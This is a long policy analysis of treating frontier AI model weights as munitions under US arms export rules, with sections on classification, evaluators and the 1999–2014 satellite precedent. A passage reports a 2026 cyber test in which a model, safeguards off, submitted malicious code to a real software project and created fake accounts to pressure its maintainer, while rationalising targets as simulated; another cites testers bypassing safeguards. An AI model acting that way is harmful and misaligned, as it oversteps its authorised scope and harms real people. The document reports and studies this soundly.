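No other ally has an exemption this broad. Under 4E091, companies from 18 places outside the United States, including France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, could have received weights without a license. Companies from those four countries would need a license under the current ITAR.

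### Products that contain the model

A defense article stays under the ITAR when it is built into a civilian product. A German carmaker that installed the listed model in its cars as a voice assistant would therefore need State's approval to export each car from Germany. If it instead loaded the weights after selling a car in Brazil, it would need approval to transfer the weights there. The carmaker would have a good reason to buy a slightly weaker French or Chinese model if one were available without these conditions. Satellite makers faced the same rule after 1999, and foreign competitors advertised products free of ITAR parts.

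Under Commerce's less strict rule, a product made abroad is usually outside the EAR if controlled American content makes up no more than 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for products going to a few embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba. The calculation can be difficult for software and technology, but most cars with an American voice assistant would fall well below the limit.

A competitor that trained its own model on the listed model's answers would produce new weights, with none copied from the listed model. The new model would be a defense article under the ITAR only if it met the terms of the Munitions List entry itself.

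### Publishing weights and research

Posting the listed weights on a public website would export them to every country at once, including China. DDTC would not license that, so the developer would have to rely on the ITAR's exclusion for information in the "public domain". The exclusion lists channels such as bookstores, newsstands, subscriptions open to anyone, second-class mail, public libraries, patents, public conferences in the United States and university research. The list predates the web and does not include websites. The remaining channel is public release in any form, which requires prior approval from the responsible government agency.

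A developer planning to release open weights would be safest asking the government first. The rules do not specify whether a company may use one of the other channels to make its own technical data public without asking. A developer that did so, for example by handing out drives at a US conference, would risk prosecution on an untested reading of the rules. As with encryption, the wording of State's entry would also matter, because the public-domain exclusion is part of the definition of technical data and might not apply to weights that State had named as software.

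Research papers would need review too. A paper on why large models sometimes deceive their users might describe unpublished details of how the listed model works. If that information was required to develop or operate the model, it would be technical data until someone lawfully published it. The provision for university research would not help the developer's own scientists, because it covers only accredited institutions of higher learning. A university also loses this protection if it accepts restrictions on publishing the results, as it would if a professor received access to the weights on condition of secrecy.

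An entry could also affect models that other people have already published. The ITAR apply to foreign defense articles as well as American ones. If a Chinese company released a model that met the terms of the entry, an American startup that downloaded it, trained it further and sent the result to its Toronto office might need a license, even though anyone in Toronto could download the original. The EAR would not cover the original, because it would be published information.

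The main differences between the two systems are these:

| | ITAR (State) | EAR (Commerce) |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality of foreign staff | Every citizenship ever held, and any current permanent residency | Most recent citizenship or permanent residency |
| Minimum content | None; a listed item stays controlled inside any product | Foreign-made products are usually exempt at or below 25 percent controlled US content, or 10 percent for a few countries |
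| Published information | Only through listed channels or with government approval | Anything public without limits on further distribution, including on websites |
| Allied exemptions | Approved parties in Australia and the UK; separate rules for Canada | Vary by item; many items need no license for allies |
| Registration | Manufacturers, exporters and providers of defense services | None |

### Penalties

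State can fine a company for violating ITAR even if the company did not know it was breaking the rules. The maximum for each violation is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed sum was $1,200,000 in the version of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Civil penalty* on the legal site Casemine, and State adjusts it for inflation. The equivalent fixed sum under the EAR was $374,474 in 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *Annual increase in civil monetary penalties for OFAC State Commerce and DOE*. For a frontier model, the limit based on transaction value might matter more. If the developer sold a copy of the weights for $500 million without a license, the maximum fine for that sale would be $1 billion.

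Settlements tend to be far below the maximum. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$36 million penalty compliance measures imposed for export violations* describes a company that paid $36 million for 116 violations, or about $310,000 each. The violations included sending technical data to China and failing to report changes to its registration. The company had disclosed all of them voluntarily and cooperated with the State Department, so a company that hid its violations could expect a harsher penalty.

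A willful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. So is willfully making a false statement or omitting an important fact in a registration or license application, according to the Code of Federal Regulations text on CustomsMobile. The ITAR also generally bar anyone under indictment for an export crime from taking part in activities the regulations cover. If a developer's main product were a defense article, an indictment could stop much of its business long before any trial.

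### What the model says to its users

Unlike the duties above, a developer's responsibility for its model's answers does not depend on the weights being on the Munitions List, because the ITAR define technical data by its content. If a chatbot with unlisted weights gives a detailed design for a missile part to a user in Tehran, or to an Iranian student on a visa in Chicago, an export has taken place.

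Every model in the Law Reform Institute's test produced probable technical data, which suggests that this already happens. The institute did not measure how often such answers appear. It also did not disclose which categories it tested, to avoid helping anyone evade the rules, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

A developer would naturally argue that a model trained on public text only repeats public information. Just Security answers that a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no single source contained. It also says that some of the training text may never have passed through the channels the ITAR lists, and that a private reply to one user is not publication. The point about private replies seems right but adds little, because a model that quotes a library book to one person is still passing on public information. The argument about combining facts is stronger when the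 model adds a missing step than when it arranges published facts in a useful order, and DDTC would have to decide where to draw the line between the two.

A developer has no reliable way to comply. Deciding whether a single answer is technical data can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the user's nationality and location, which users can lie about. Refusing every question near a controlled subject would block much ordinary work in aerospace, manufacturing and computing. Filters help, but Just Security cites research in which professional testers got past safety defenses more than 70 percent of the time. It argues that a user's trickery would not automatically excuse the developer, since civil liability does not depend on intent. It proposes that the government set strict expectations for the most dangerous subjects and looser ones elsewhere, taking into account what foreign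 models will already reveal.

The risk also exists inside the company. Developers often use new models internally before they have added all the safeguards, and those models may be more capable than any they have released. A foreign employee who asked one an engineering question could receive technical data without anyone intending it. A developer therefore has reason to adopt a technology control plan now, even though no weights are on any export control list.

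Listing the weights would not turn all of the model's answers into technical data. A lease summary, for example, would be no more controlled than it is today, though the developer might still need approval to let a foreign customer use the model to write it.

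## How munitions status differs from classification, and what it would hide

If model weights were on the Munitions List, a San Francisco developer would need permission to show them to most foreigners but could still show them to any US person. Classification would restrict Americans' access too. Most of the different restrictions that people lump together as "military secrecy" would require a separate decision or a contract, not just a listing.

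### Controlled information, classification and clearances

Export controls apply to information that a company creates with its own money, even if the company never deals with the government. The government's systems for protecting information, by contrast, start with material that the government owns or that someone handles on its behalf.

*Controlled unclassified information* (CUI) is the milder of these. It covers unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows agencies to protect, such as tax records and export-controlled technical data. President Obama created the category in 2010, with Executive Order 13556, to replace the various labels agencies had been using. A recipient needs a lawful government purpose but not a security clearance. The rules exclude information that a company keeps in its own systems and neither received from an agency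 nor created for one. Weights on the developer's own servers would therefore not be CUI, even if State added them to the Munitions List, though a technical description of them in DDTC's licensing files probably would be.

*Classification* is secrecy in the ordinary sense. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, lets an official with "original classification authority" classify information if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security and the official can describe that damage. The level depends on the expected severity: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Eligible subjects include weapons systems, cryptology, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security, so a frontier model could easily fit one of them.

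Ownership is the harder condition to meet. The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. Under the security rules for contractors, an agency can classify a company's own work only if the work incorporates classified information the company had already received, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in the work. An ordinary subscription to the developer's API would probably not give the government that interest.

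To see classified information, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know" the particular material. The person's employer usually needs a *facility clearance* as well, and an agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company for one. The government then examines the company's foreign ownership and clears its key managers, and the company must appoint a security officer and run a program to detect insider threats.

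| Restriction | Who may see the material | Who decides | Covers private work without a contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITAR export control | Any US person, and foreign persons with a license or exemption | State, with Defense's concurrence on what to list | Yes |
| CUI | Anyone with a lawful government purpose | The responsible agency, within categories set by law or policy | No |
| Classification | People with a clearance, a signed agreement and a need to know | Officials with original classification authority | Generally no |
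| Cleared-facility rules | Cleared employees of a cleared company | The sponsoring agency and the government's industrial security office | No |

Under separate statutes, the government can order secrecy for a private inventor's patent application and can restrict nuclear-weapons information whoever created it.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine whether the government could classify AI research as it classifies nuclear research. They consider this a sound policy, but conclude that Congress would first have to pass a new law and that courts would probably treat a ban on publication as a prior restraint. Their scheme would cover research findings. For models, they discuss an approval process like those for aircraft and drugs.

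### Who could work on a listed model

Many items on the Munitions List are not secret. Silencers, for example, are on the list, and American hunters legally own them. The ITAR have a separate category for classified articles that no other entry describes, which would be unnecessary if listing an item made it classified.

The developer could therefore give a copy of its listed weights to a startup in Austin without applying for a license, provided that only US persons had access to them. No one at the startup would need a background check. An American professor could also study the model, and an American journalist could observe the research.

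Classification would exclude many more people than a munitions listing. Of the 1,000 researchers in the invented laboratory, 600 were US persons who could keep working after a listing. If 150 of those hold green cards, classification would leave at most 450 researchers eligible, because only US citizens can get an ordinary security clearance. Each of them would have to pass an investigation before starting. A noncitizen with rare expertise can sometimes get a limited authorization that does not cover Top Secret material.

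A model on the Munitions List could still become classified later, though the State Department could not classify it just by listing it. For example, if an intelligence agency paid the developer to train a version on secret reports, the agency could classify that version whether or not the original was listed.

### License files

If model weights were on the Munitions List, the Arms Export Control Act would generally bar public disclosure of information from their license applications, including under the Freedom of Information Act, unless the Secretary of State decided that release was in the national interest. For example, if the State Department let a customer in Seoul have the weights on condition that it ran them only on machines with no internet connection, the public might never learn of the condition.

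The State Department normally cannot withhold the countries that receive licensed articles, or the types and quantities of those articles. Those facts reveal a lot about a rifle export but very little about a model export. For example, a record that one copy of a model went to South Korea would omit the important facts, which are who can use the copy and what safeguards come with it.

Commerce already keeps most of this secret, since ECRA also protects license applications and decisions. In June, the public learned the wording of the first Anthropic letter only because Bloomberg published it. Moving the weights to State would make the scope of the control more visible, because State would publish the new entry in the Federal Register, though a Category XXI decision might be less visible. The confidentiality rule binds only the government, so the developer could publish its own application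 after removing any technical data. Congressional committees could still ask for the files.

### What foreign regulators could see

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they built them. The European Commission can request that documentation and evaluate models itself, through an API or with access to source code.

Unpublished details of a listed model's architecture and training would probably be technical data, so sending them to the European Commission would be an export. The ITAR have no general exemption for European regulators. The developer could apply for a license naming the Commission, and the State Department could approve it in full, limit it to certain officials or refuse. If it refused, the developer might face a European fine if it withheld the details or an American prosecution if it sent them. The developer could avoid this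 conflict by no longer offering the model in Europe.

The ITAR's definition of technical data excludes basic marketing information and "general system descriptions". Without a license, a regulator could therefore still receive a summary of the model's purpose and abilities, much like those developers already publish. It would have trouble getting the details needed to check the summary.

### Two tests by the UK AI Security Institute

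In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two frontier models for dangerous abilities, both of which would be likely candidates for the US Munitions List.

In July, the UK AISI challenged Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public releases. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

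The institute then rebuilt the situation as a simulation to find out why the model had behaved this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

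In its other test, AISI evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also with cyber safeguards off. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

An evaluator can run tests like these through an API or on its own copy of the weights. For a listed model, the approvals would differ.

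If State decided that plain API access is not a defense service, AISI could send its prompts without any approval. But for tests of this kind, the developer's engineers also have to set up a version without safeguards, and they may explain how to get the best performance out of it. The developer would probably need an approved agreement or an exemption for that help.

The exemption for Australia and the United Kingdom is the most promising route because it covers defense services as well as defense articles, so it would apply to the developer's help and to the weights. AISI would have to keep the weights in the United Kingdom, Australia or the United States, so it could not run them on rented servers in Ireland. It might also need separate approval for some staff who are not British.

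The ITAR exempt some transfers that a US agency makes itself or directs in writing, so CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, might also be able to arrange a joint test with the British.

Other evaluators would have fewer options:

| Evaluator | Testing through an API | Holding the weights |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Perhaps no approval for plain use; UK exemption for the developer's help | UK exemption, unless State excludes weights |
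| Private evaluator in London | The same, if it becomes an Authorized User | The same, if it becomes an Authorized User |
| Government institute in Paris or Tokyo | Perhaps no approval for plain use; an approved agreement for the developer's help | License |
| Evaluator in Boston with a German researcher on a visa | The same for work involving the researcher | License for the researcher |
| Evaluator in Boston with only US persons | No approval | No approval |

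These are inferences from the general rules, since the State Department has never applied them to a model. If they are right, a small evaluator would have a strong reason to assign only US persons to listed models, regardless of its other employees' skills.

### What the testers could publish

AISI could probably still have announced that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network in every completed run, because a success rate describes what a model can do but does not help anyone build or operate it. The main findings about Mythos 5's reasoning would probably also fall outside the definition of technical data, because they describe the model's behavior.

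AISI would take a greater risk by publishing a report that explained how the developer had removed the safeguards, or how particular parts of the network produced the bad reasoning. Those details might be technical data, which AISI would need American permission to release. Researchers who studied the weights directly would have this problem more often than those who studied only the model's answers.

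In October, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the Mythos 5 incident on the same day, so readers could compare the developer's explanation with the tester's. A listing would still allow this, but lawyers on both sides would have to review the drafts, and if they cut the technical passages, readers would have less evidence to judge between the two accounts.

### Restrictions on foreign testers without a listing

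The US government has already limited foreign testing by informal means. By July 2026, the White House was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

In September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organizations without first submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company had never bypassed the institute before. It is unclear who made the decision. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) says that Anthropic declined to submit the model, while Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. OpenAI's new Astra model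 did go to AISI that month.

The government's role became clearer two weeks later, when the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked both companies to keep their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports the request, citing a Politico story. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", which is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of Astra earlier in the month. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before it shared the models with partners.

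By October 11 the administration had reversed itself. Developers could again give AISI early access, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The request lasted less than three weeks. If the models had been on the Munitions List, the British exemption might have given the developers a legal basis for sharing them with AISI, though a company that depends on government goodwill might still have complied with a request not to share them. But officials who wanted to keep a listed model from AISI could have excluded it from the exemption, and restoring access would then have required another rule or a license.

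### The cryptography findings

The government went further in responding to AI-assisted code-breaking research. While testing unreleased models in 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and both companies told the US government. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, publicly urged a faster move to newer post-quantum encryption.

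The NSA had also asked the companies to stop their AI-powered cryptography research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all paused it, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied.

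In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not mention a pause or cite a munitions listing, a classification decision or any other legal order. The companies endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

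The NSA is considering stricter rules that may require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and demand that the agency get a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

On the ordinary reading of the classification order, the NSA would have trouble requiring clearances for work a company did alone with its own money. It would have a better case if the company used classified information from the agency in the research, or if the agency funded the work. A company that worked closely with the NSA could therefore make its later results subject to classification, even if its original discovery was not.

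One of Reuters' sources said the government might classify some non-American cryptographers' own work, leaving them unable to read it. A Chinese cryptographer with a green card could continue the project under a munitions listing but would have to leave if it required a clearance.

Mark and Scher recount an older case of voluntary secrecy in science, in which physicists led by Leo Szilard withheld nuclear results from publication before the United States had an atomic-weapons program. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got their own measurement wrong, turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it.

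That example supports keeping some discoveries quiet, but it depended on the Germans' mistake. Two companies have now independently found weaknesses in internet cryptography within months of each other, so a third could probably do the same. As the security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has sided with the government, saying officials were right to decide how companies conduct code-breaking research and who sees the results.

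### Protection against theft

The case for tighter access is stronger for weights than for mathematical findings. A foreign laboratory can rediscover a theorem by reasoning, but it cannot recreate a particular file of weights that way. It has to steal the file or train its own model, which takes a great deal of computing power. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the American companies' work on encryption, and the companies are responsible for their own security. If fewer people can access the weights, a spy has fewer people to recruit and fewer passwords to steal. The threat of prison under the AECA might also deter employees who would break a company's confidentiality agreement.

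A munitions listing would be a blunt way to get this protection. It would exclude many foreign employees regardless of whether they were trustworthy, and it would not require the developer to vet its American employees. The ITAR also set no general cybersecurity standard for unclassified technical data. DDTC could attach security conditions to a license, but a developer that employed only US persons and sold nothing abroad would not need a license, so it could keep listed weights on a poorly protected server.

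Commerce's abandoned entry, 4E091, was more specific on this point because it set conditions on storage and output rates. Facility clearances also address theft more directly, through background checks and insider-threat programs, but they exclude more people and depend on a government contract. Congress or State could write security standards for frontier weights without adopting the rest of either system.

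The protection would also lose value as foreign developers caught up. A Reuters source mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that is about right, keeping a model's weights secret would matter a great deal for the first three months but much less after three years.

### Oversight by license holders and cleared reviewers

Some oversight could continue almost unchanged under a listing. CAISI could test a model before release, and American evaluators with only US persons on staff would need no approval. State could also write the entry to let AISI and a few similar institutes in allied countries test listed models before release, without a new application for each model.

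If a model were classified, cleared reviewers could still do part of this work. Government testers could try to defeat its safeguards, congressional committees could receive secret briefings, and an inspector general could investigate how an agency used it. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to test the best models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis.

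VandeHei also reports that the NSA already examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He does not name the models or give the reasons. Such reviewers may well stop a dangerous release, but outsiders cannot tell whether they applied the same standard to every company. Four House members asked the same question about the June order. If weights were listed, State could answer part of it by publishing how many applications it refused and its general reasons, without releasing technical data.

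## Commercial satellites on the munitions list, 1999 to 2014

No AI developer has yet worked under munitions rules for its models, but American satellite makers did so for a largely civilian product from March 1999 until late 2014. During that time, the law treated a satellite that relayed television as a defense article. Government surveys from the period show fairly well how the rules affected sales talks, hiring and suppliers, but they are much less useful for judging how much the rules contributed to the industry's decline.

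### How satellites became munitions

The State Department licensed satellite exports until 1996, when the government moved licensing of commercial communications satellites to Commerce to ease the burden on industry. Chinese rockets carried some American satellites into orbit. After a Long March 3B carrying the US-built satellite Intelsat 708 failed catastrophically, engineers from two American companies, Loral and Hughes, met Chinese engineers to review China's analysis of the failure. The Americans disagreed with that analysis and wrote their own report, which named two other possible causes and recommended more tests.

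The Defense Department concluded that this report had very likely led China to the true cause. A House committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox investigated this and other transfers of technology to China. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) reproduces a passage from the committee's 1999 report, including the Defense Department's finding that the companies had committed "a serious export control violation" by performing a defense service without a license. The committee was concerned about missiles, because advice that makes a satellite launcher more reliable can also improve a missile.

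In October 1998, before the report came out, Congress passed the defense authorization act for fiscal 1999, which returned satellites and related items to the US Munitions List from March 15, 1999 and took away the President's power to remove them. According to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), these were the only dual-use items that the law required to be controlled as defense articles. The act also required the Defense Department to monitor technical exchanges, at the exporter's expense, for launches of US satellites abroad, except in NATO countries and other major allies.

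The new law covered much more than the offense that prompted it. Loral and Hughes had helped with a rocket, and the Defense Department had assumed in its finding that such help already required a license. The law also applied to selling a television satellite to a Japanese company for launch from French Guiana.

### Talking to customers and insurers

A company selling a satellite has to discuss technical details with the buyer, the launch provider and the insurer. Under the ITAR, it could not start those discussions or take part in bidding until State approved a technical assistance agreement. The Air Force Research Laboratory found that State took an average of 52 days to process an agreement in 2003 and 106 days in 2006. Arms licensing in general also slowed. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Impacts of U.S. Export Control Policies on Science and Technology Activities* (2009)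 cites the Government Accountability Office's finding that the median processing time for a license rose from 13 days in 2002 to 26 in 2006, when the backlog passed 10,000 cases.

State denied only about 1 percent of the space companies' applications, so most complaints were about delays and conditions. Defense wanted 45 days' notice to send a monitor to an overseas meeting and 15 days to review technical data. One large company said that monitoring could add more than $300,000 to the cost of an international program, enough to lose the company the contract. Another wanted its existing insurance agreement to let it tell insurers why a rocket had failed, without applying for a separate license. A third objected to having to send Defense the same briefing on a fault ten times, once for each of ten customers.

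The monitoring did not match the risk very well. According to the Departments of Defense and State, the law required physical security in Russia for a table made to hold a satellite, even after workers had moved the satellite onto the rocket. It did not require monitoring when American and Russian engineers discussed how to modify a Russian engine for a new American rocket. Defense could choose to monitor those talks, but only at its own expense.

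The rules also affected hiring. One large company told the Air Force Research Laboratory, "After several experiences, we do not hire foreign nationals." Another said each foreign hire required an export license, a technology control plan, special training, changes to buildings and computer networks, and someone to escort and monitor the employee. It hired foreigners only for highly specialized skills it could not find among US citizens. No company in the survey reported layoffs because of export controls, and the surveyed workforce grew 22 percent between 2003 and 2006. The rules did harm by limiting whom companies could hire, which employment totals do not show.

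### Minor parts and "ITAR-free" satellites

The United States was the only spacefaring country that controlled every part modified in any way for a commercial satellite. A European manufacturer that used one such American part needed US permission to send the finished satellite to a customer or a launch site outside Europe. The Departments of Defense and State acknowledged that this gave foreign companies a reason to avoid American suppliers, even for insignificant parts.

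Some American suppliers gave up sales that may not have needed a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) quotes a large company that declined to sell magnets to a Canadian satellite supplier. The customer said the magnets were not controlled, but the company found the rules too hard to interpret and did not want to take the risk.

Most license applications for satellite parts going to friendly countries were a formality. In 2011, the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 such applications for 36 partner countries. It approved 95.7 percent without conditions and another 4 percent with conditions.

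European companies began to advertise satellites and components as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no parts subject to the American munitions rules. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the makers of one star tracker, an instrument that a spacecraft uses to find its orientation, replaced its American components with French ones after a European Space Agency study of the ITAR. More than a third of the companies surveyed said ITAR-free products had affected them. By the 2014 assessment, American companies also reported ITAR-free competition from Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel. Some had licensed their own technology to foreign manufacturers, knowing that this would create future competitors.

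An ITAR-free satellite could also fly on a Chinese rocket without American permission. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* describes one that the European operator Eutelsat planned to launch on a Long March in 2010, for as much as 40 percent less than Western bids. Congress had tightened the rules because of American companies' dealings with Chinese launch providers, but the rules helped to create these satellites.

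### How much market share the rules cost

The most detailed figures on market share come from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which combined industry and launch data with a mandatory BIS survey. The survey went to 274 companies and business units, and 202 responded. The American share fell on each of three measures:

| US share of | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
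| World satellite manufacturing revenue, commercial and government | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched, all orbits | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched, geostationary orbit only | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |

People who cite the drop from 63 to 42 percent as the harm done by the ITAR are using the measure that fell most. Changes in what customers were buying explain much of the decline on the second measure. In the late 1990s, American companies built most of the satellites for large low-orbit telephone networks such as Iridium and Globalstar. Once those networks were in place, orders for such satellites largely stopped. Excluding low-orbit satellites, the second measure fell by 10 percentage points instead of 19.

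Timing also weakens the case against the ITAR. A satellite takes several years to go from order to launch, so many of those launched between 1999 and 2001 had been ordered under Commerce's rules. Yet 6 points of the 10-point drop in the geostationary measure had occurred by 2001. The revenue share fell from about 63 percent in 1999 to 40 percent in 2001 and was only slightly higher in 2006. The "before" period for launches also includes 1994 and 1995, when State still controlled communications satellites. American companies had a large market share under those earlier, less sweeping controls.

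A general slump in telecommunications cannot by itself explain the fall in revenue share, because worldwide manufacturing revenue averaged a little over $10 billion a year in all three periods. A slump could still have hurt American companies more than their foreign competitors if it mainly affected the kinds of satellites the Americans built, but the laboratory did not estimate this effect separately.

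European governments also helped their satellite makers compete by investing directly in their commercial business, while the US government supported American makers indirectly, through its military and civil agencies' own needs. European manufacturers introduced three new satellite platforms in about five years, while American manufacturers had introduced none since 1999. In the survey, 58 percent of responses about barriers to foreign markets named US export controls, and 16 percent named countries' preferences for their own suppliers. Those responses came from companies that wanted looser rules, and the two barriers overlap, since some foreign buyers preferred local suppliers because of the ITAR.

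For comparison, American rockets' share of the international commercial launch market fell from 40 percent in 1996–2000 to 20 percent in 2002–2006. The laboratory attributed this mainly to price competition and the end of the low-orbit boom, which had little to do with the 1999 change. Satellite makers probably did lose some business because of the munitions rules, particularly for parts, but the market-share figures cannot show how much.

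### Lost sales

Companies in the 2007 study reported losing $2.35 billion in sales because of ITAR licensing between 2003 and 2006, or $588 million a year. That was about 1 percent of the industry's total revenue, but it was equal to 17 percent of the roughly $13.6 billion these companies did sell abroad over those four years. The $2.35 billion does not include opportunities they never pursued.

Compliance costs were highest for small suppliers as a share of foreign sales. They were 6 to 8 percent for companies making simpler parts and materials, compared with about 1 percent for the largest contractors.

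The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later ran a much larger survey, which 3,780 organizations answered. Of these, 995 had used the export-control system for space products between 2009 and 2012, and 35 percent of those 995 reported losing sales. Their losses totaled between $988 million and $2 billion over the four years, or roughly $250 million to $500 million a year. These figures do not show that losses had fallen since the earlier survey, because BIS asked different organizations, let them report losses in broad ranges, and counted losses from Commerce's controls as well as State's.

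The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, gave a far higher estimate. It put the losses from 1999 to 2009 at $21 billion in satellite revenue and about 9,000 direct jobs a year, according to SpaceDaily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*. Blaming the ITAR for the whole fall in average American revenue since 1996–98, and assuming that the gap stayed the same after 2006, gives a similar figure of about $22 billion. Because the fall also had other causes, $21 billion is better treated as an upper limit.

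*Health of the U.S. Space Industrial Base*, a 2008 study by a working group at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), is often cited as further evidence. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that smaller suppliers were hit especially hard because they needed export sales to help pay for research. The working group relied on a government survey of more than 200 companies, apparently the same one the Air Force used, so the two studies should not count as independent findings.

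### Whether the controls slowed China

The best defense of the 1999 law is that it kept American engineers from helping Chinese rocket makers again. The Departments of Defense and State said that monitoring at more than 100 launches between fiscal 2000 and early fiscal 2010 helped prevent any known unauthorized transfer of technology. That is encouraging, although some transfers may have gone unnoticed. The departments considered expert advice more dangerous than hardware, because a country that lacks a skill learns more from an engineer who has it than from taking a satellite apart.

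The controls on parts also worked in at least one case. China tried to buy a complete, working set of European imaging satellites, but US reexport rules blocked the sale because the satellites contained American technology. The departments did not want to loosen controls on that technology, so this case supports strict rules for advanced imaging satellites more than for television satellites.

China's space program grew quickly despite the controls. In 2010 it made 15 launches, one more than the United States, and put up nine remote-sensing satellites and five navigation satellites. The departments attributed some of this progress to espionage and reverse engineering. They noted that BIS and the Justice Department had identified at least 26 major cases since 2006 that linked China to the acquisition of controlled American goods or information. They also warned that China would buy more if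 the United States relaxed its rules. China might have advanced faster without the controls, but there is no way to observe that.

Besides the munitions listing, sanctions that Congress imposed after the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown barred China from launching American satellites without a presidential waiver. The last four American satellites launched on Chinese rockets before the 2012 report went up in December 1998 and June 1999, under waivers for exports that Commerce had approved earlier.

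The State and Defense departments concluded that keeping less sensitive satellites on the munitions list gave "limited national security benefits". Their view carries more weight than the industry's because State ran the controls, Defense did the monitoring, and neither stood to gain from sales. But they warned that without adequate Commerce controls, even ordinary satellites could significantly improve another country's military.

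### The return to Commerce

Three attempts in Congress to loosen the satellite rules failed between 2000 and 2004. In January 2013, less than a year after the departments' report, President Obama signed a defense act that restored the President's authority to decide which satellites belonged on the munitions list. The Defense Department then reviewed the whole category. It kept on the list items that were inherently military, as well as items that gave a critical military or intelligence advantage and were available almost exclusively from the United States.

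On May 13, 2014, the State Department published a narrower munitions category for spacecraft, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created matching Commerce entries. The main one, ECCN 9A515, covers spacecraft, ground stations and parts specially designed for them. Three others cover test and production equipment, software and technology. According to BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014), the changes for radiation-hardened microchips took effect on June 27 and the rest on November 10. Spy satellites, anti-satellite weapons and high-performance imaging satellites stayed under State Department control, as did some satellites with civil uses.

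Commerce still controlled the satellites transferred to it. Exporters needed a license for most countries, although many items could go to close allies under an exception. A European satellite with a small amount of American content could now usually be resold without US permission, except to China. A commenter asked BIS to let satellites with up to 25 percent American content go to China. BIS refused and kept the limit at zero, so even one specially designed American connector would bring a satellite bound for China under US control.

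The 2014 survey could only forecast the reform's effects. BIS counted 1,288 respondents, most of them small businesses, that did not use the export-control system but supplied the kinds of products the reform was about to move off the munitions list. None of the surveys covers the years after the change, so they cannot show whether American suppliers won back lost customers.

### What carries over to model weights

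Applying this history to AI is a matter of inference, and the two industries differ in ways that push in both directions.

The experience with foreign customers and rival suppliers is the part of the satellite case that applies best to AI models. Many satellite makers replaced American parts even though they had to redesign and test their products to do so. A software company can often switch to another developer's model much faster. Delays would also matter more for AI models. A 106-day wait is a nuisance in a satellite project that lasts several years, but Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 in September, so a similar wait could have lasted for most of the time that Mythos 5 was the newest version.

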